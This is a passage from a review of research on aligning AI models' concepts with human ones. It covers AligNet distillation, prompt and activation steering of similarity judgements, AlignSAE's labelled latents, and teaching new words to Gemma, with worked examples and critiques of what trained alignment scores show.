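Human judgements are expensive to collect, and the THINGS choices cover a limited set of objects. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore built a model that imitates people and used it to generate as many judgements as they needed. Their method, AligNet, has three steps:

1. They made a teacher from SigLIP-So400m, a large image model, by fitting a linear map to human choices, much as Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues had done for other vision models. This time they fitted the map to the probability of each choice, as estimated by VICE, so the teacher also learned where people are unsure. A penalty kept the map's matrix close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which protects the fine detail in the original vectors.
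2. They used the teacher to sort ImageNet photographs into clusters, then drew trios with two images from one cluster and one from another. The teacher gave each of the three pairs a probability of being the most similar.
3. They trained other models, the students, to give the same probabilities as the teacher. A second penalty kept each student's weights close to their original values.

For each trio, the student's loss is

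Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives robin and penguin 0.7, robin and bat 0.2, and penguin and bat 0.1. A student that gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.37. One that gives 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 makes the same choice as the teacher, but still has a loss of 0.07 for misjudging which pair comes second.

The teacher model matched 61.7 per cent of human choices on THINGS, where the ceiling is about 67 per cent. The researchers collected the Levels dataset from 473 people to test the student models at several levels of abstraction. The ranges below run from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

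| What the trio tests | Before | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Differences within a category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Category boundaries | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The gains were largest for broad categories, where ViT-B, an ordinary image classifier, had scored barely above chance. Its vectors for lizards had been close to those for some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After retraining, the lizard vectors were close to those for other animals.

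Some retrained models scored higher than people. This can happen because the researchers compared models with the majority's choice, but compared each person with the majority of the others. If four out of five people pick the bat, a model that picks the bat scores 100 per cent, while the people average 80 per cent.

The students also matched similarity judgements from earlier studies more closely. For pictures that people had arranged by similarity, one correlation rose more than 14-fold, but it must have started below about 0.07, since a correlation cannot exceed 1.

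On ordinary vision tasks, each model received one labelled example per class. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. It also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that models tend to misclassify, with gains for every model. Each model was compared with its own earlier version, so part of the gain may come from imitating a large and capable teacher, regardless of what that teacher had learned from people.

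### Whether retrained features are easier to understand

The paper's abstract presents this work as a path towards more "interpretable" systems, and Google DeepMind (2025) announced it as a step towards more "intuitive and trustworthy" ones. But the main experiments measure agreement and performance, and a search found no study testing whether people understand the retrained features better. None of the six models that Colin and colleagues tested had been retrained with AligNet.

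The main reason to expect an improvement is that, among those six models, the ones that agreed more with people at a coarse level tended to have more understandable features. But the two studies are hard to reconcile. In Colin and colleagues' pointing task, people did best with the features of a supervised ViT-B and worst with those of DINOv2. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' study, a ViT-B that had not been trained for alignment scored lowest on the broad trios in Levels and DINOv2 scored highest, the reverse of what the correlation would suggest. The two teams may have used different versions of ViT-B or calculated agreement differently. Until someone explains the difference, the correlation is a weak basis for predicting the effects of retraining.

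Similarities can also become more human-like while the features stay the same. Multiplying one number in Model A's vectors by three made its distances match people's, and the teacher's linear map works similarly. AligNet retrains the students more deeply, but its objective doesn't reward features that people can name.

A direct test would give people the pointing and describing tasks for the same model before and after retraining, and for a control model that learned from the same teacher without the human map. Automated scores would be a poor substitute. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that established interpretability measures for sparse autoencoders in vision models did not correlate with one another or with a score that its authors had validated in a user study.

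### Steering judgements by size or kind

People can switch, without any retraining, from comparing things by kind to comparing them by size, so that an orange is first more like a grape and then more like a tennis ball. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether three language models, two versions of Gemma 2 and one of Qwen 2.5, can switch in the same way. The test used 46 roughly round objects, 25 of them artefacts and 21 fruits or vegetables, with a similar spread of sizes in each group.

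Each question asked which of two objects was more like a third. The researchers steered the answers in several ways:

- With prompts, they told the model to judge by size or by kind, or showed it solved examples.
- With task vectors, they copied an activation from a run with solved examples into a run without them.
- With difference in means, they added a direction calculated in the same way as the refusal direction described earlier.
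- With a sparse autoencoder, available for only one of the models, they steered using its latents.

Prompts produced more correct answers than the other methods for both size and kind. The researchers then fitted a two-dimensional map to each set of 2,500 answers and compared it with maps fitted to people's answers. The table gives the correlations for the plain instructions.

| Instruction | Compared with people's judgements of | Gemma 27B | Gemma 9B | Qwen 14B |
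|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dimension named | kind | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Judge by kind | kind | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| No dimension named | size | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Judge by size | size | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

For kind, prompts also produced better agreement with people than the interventions did. The interventions' correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.66. For size, prompts had no reliable advantage, and telling Qwen to judge by size moved its map further from people's.

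A model can judge size correctly and still produce a map that differs from people's. Perfect size judgements would arrange the objects along a line from small to large. But if people's size judgements are still influenced somewhat by the kind of object, their map will also separate fruit from balls, and a model that ignored kind entirely would match it less well.

When the instructions named no dimension, the models tended to answer by kind. Studdiford and colleagues describe this as a privileged dimension in the models' representations, but they had no human answers to the same neutral question, and people may well favour kind too.

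The success of the prompts shows that the models can access information about size and use it when asked. But the maps are built from the models' answers, so they cannot show whether a prompt reorganises the model's representation of an orange or only affects which part of it the model uses. The weaker interventions do not show that the concepts are missing, because they acted on a single position in the text, whereas an instruction can influence the whole computation. The researchers also may not have found the best directions.

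### Latents reserved for labelled concepts

Interventions might work better if each concept had its own latent. Ordinary sparse autoencoders are trained without labels, so nothing in their training pushes them to provide one. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) added labels. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on biographies of 1,000 invented people and then froze it. Each question about these people asked for one of six facts, such as a person's university or date of birth.

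Their autoencoder had 10,000 free latents and six reserved ones, one for each kind of fact. After ordinary training, they added three terms to the loss:

- A binding term rewards the autoencoder when the reserved latent for the right kind of fact is the most active of the six.
- A separation term penalises correlations between the reserved latents and the free ones.
- A value term requires the reserved latents to contain enough information to predict the answer itself.

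At layer 6, in the middle of the network, the correct reserved latent was the most active for every test question in familiar wording and for 91 per cent of questions in new wording. To test whether they could steer the model's answers, the researchers asked about one fact and added the direction for another. For instance, a question about someone's date of birth produced "Wesleyan University" when they added the university direction. This worked in 85 per cent of cases at a strength of 2, but in only 54 per cent at a strength of 1 and 23 per cent at a strength of 10. (The abstract gives a success rate of 94.8 per cent.) Many of the failures were near misses, such as naming the wrong university.

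Yang and colleagues also measured how many latents each concept was spread across:

effective number = exp(−Σ B log B)

where B is each latent's share of the concept's total activation. A concept spread evenly over four latents scores 4, while one with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent scores about 2.6. Ordinary autoencoders scored in the hundreds or thousands, and AlignSAE scored about 1 in the later layers. The comparison flatters AlignSAE, because the formula as stated counts only its reserved latents. Its score could never exceed six, even if the free latents held many copies of the same information.

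The results of leaving out each term are more informative.

| Training | Right latent most active, new wording | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 91% | 85% |
| No binding term | 17% | 5% |
| No separation term | 69% | 5% |
| No value term | 17% | 72% |

Chance in the first column is 17 per cent. Without the separation term, the reserved latents still usually identified the right concept but gave almost no control over the answer. Yang and colleagues attribute this to leakage into the free latents. Without the value term, the labels were no better than chance, but swaps still often worked, though only at a strength of 100. The latents could therefore match a concept without giving much control over the answer, or the reverse.

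Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one match results from their training and may not reflect how GPT-2 itself organises the facts. GPT-2 stayed frozen, so the method gave people labelled controls for the model without making its concepts more human. The evidence also comes mainly from small sets of sharply defined relations. A concept like *bird*, which has typical and doubtful cases, would be harder to label.

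### New words for machine concepts

All these methods start from concepts that people already have. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people also need to learn concepts from machines. Its premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept. On this view, understanding and controlling machines is a communication problem, and people need short ways to refer to unfamiliar concepts. Calling a unit a "sentiment neuron" can mislead researchers by suggesting that it tracks what people mean by sentiment, while a new word would remind them that it probably tracks something different.

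Hewitt and colleagues' best example of people learning from a machine is earlier work by Lisa Schut and colleagues, who extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program, and taught them to four leading grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues accept that ordinary language may already be able to describe any concept, but say that the descriptions could be long and hard to combine. Their claim is therefore more modest than their title, since long descriptions can still convey understanding.

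Researchers tested a way to teach new words to a language model, Gemma. They added one word to its vocabulary and trained only the vector for that word, using pairs of better and worse responses to prompts that contained it. They did not change the rest of the model, so it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

One new word replaced "ensure" in requests for responses of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. The original model never met the length limits on the test questions, but with the new word it met them much more often. Another new word was used to request variety. When Gemma had to guess a whole number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, so after 100 guesses it had only about a 20 per cent chance of naming a randomly chosen number. Guessing each number with equal probability would give a 69 per cent chance after ten guesses (1 − (8/9)¹⁰). This word greatly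 increased Gemma's chances.

Length and variety are human concepts, so these examples only show people communicating with a machine. The researchers trained a third word, which came closer to the paper's main claim, on responses that Gemma itself had rated highly or poorly, to capture the model's own idea of "good". Gemma rated responses that were "extremely" good in this sense 3.8 out of 5 on average, and those that were "extremely not" good 3.2. The word had some of the intended effect, but nobody tested whether people could learn what it meant.

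In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma to explain its new words. They checked each explanation by putting it in the prompt in place of the word. Averaged across seven simple concepts, the new words closed 92 per cent of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples, and longer explanations closed 83 per cent. A stronger model had compiled the longer explanations from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, and may have picked up on the style of those answers as well as their content.

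Some single-word explanations were surprising. For example, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant a one-sentence answer. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym, but they did not ask people what "a lack answer" means, and some might guess that it should be short. The test shows that an explanation works on a model, but it does not show whether a person understands it.

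### Changing the model or teaching people

Moving a model towards human concepts requires less of its users, but could remove useful distinctions. For example, a lizard can resemble a leaf in colour and texture, and a system that detects camouflaged animals might need to represent that resemblance. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that human judgements contain flaws and contradictions, and may differ systematically between cultures. Perfect agreement with human judgements may therefore not be desirable.

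AligNet provides little evidence of such losses so far. Its student models generally got better at judging differences within categories, and their one-example accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases. But these tests use categories that people have already named, so they could miss the loss of a distinction that people have not named. A chess program trained to group positions as grandmasters do might score well on every test of human chess concepts but lose distinctions that grandmasters could have learned from it.

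New words preserve such distinctions, but people have to learn them. The four people who learned from AlphaZero were among the best chess players in the world. A hospital could not expect every doctor to learn hundreds of words for patterns in scans, particularly if an updated model might need different ones. The effort is easier to justify when the model has learned something valuable that its users do not know. If a photo organiser classifies lizards as plants, retraining the model is much more sensible than teaching people its category.

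Researchers can also combine the two approaches. AlignSAE's free latents can encode information that the labelled concepts do not cover, so researchers could examine these latents for concepts worth naming.

### What a trained score is evidence for

A high alignment score is more informative when nobody trained the model to achieve it. Suppose 80 per cent of models with human-like concepts pass an alignment test, and 20 per cent of other models do. If a model is equally likely to be either kind, a pass raises the chance that its concepts are human-like from 50 to 80 per cent. If training on the test raises the pass rates to 99 and 90 per cent without changing any model's concepts, a pass raises that chance only from 50 to 52 per cent.

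Training might also make a model's concepts more human-like, as intended. With an embedding-based measure, a higher score does reflect a real change in the similarities between the model's embeddings, but that change may not tell us much about how the model works. Braun and colleagues gave a network's hidden activations the shape of an elephant without changing its answers, and training could similarly add human-like similarities that play little part in a model's decisions. AlignSAE without its separation term shows the same problem on a small scale, since its latents matched their target concepts but hardly affected the answers.

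Several kinds of held-out test would help:

- New tasks and new kinds of data are better than new examples of the training task. After AligNet training, models' uncertainty about broad trios correlated with people's response times at about 0.5, compared with at most 0.18 before. The training did not use response times, though it did use estimates of people's uncertainty, which are related.
- Researchers could leave a whole category out of the human data. If the teacher had never learned from choices about animals, it would be more impressive if its students still moved lizards closer to other animals.
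- A control model could learn from judgements with the same statistical structure but no human content. Any improvement it shared with the aligned model would not be evidence for the value of human concepts.
- Interventions could test whether the model uses the new structure, for example whether changing its activations for *animal* changes only its answers about animals.
- The pointing and describing tasks would help too, if participants did not know which version of a model they were seeing.

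These tests remain independent only if researchers do not use them to choose between models. A team that trains 20 versions and releases the one with the best score on Levels has partly optimised for Levels, even if Levels was not in the training data.
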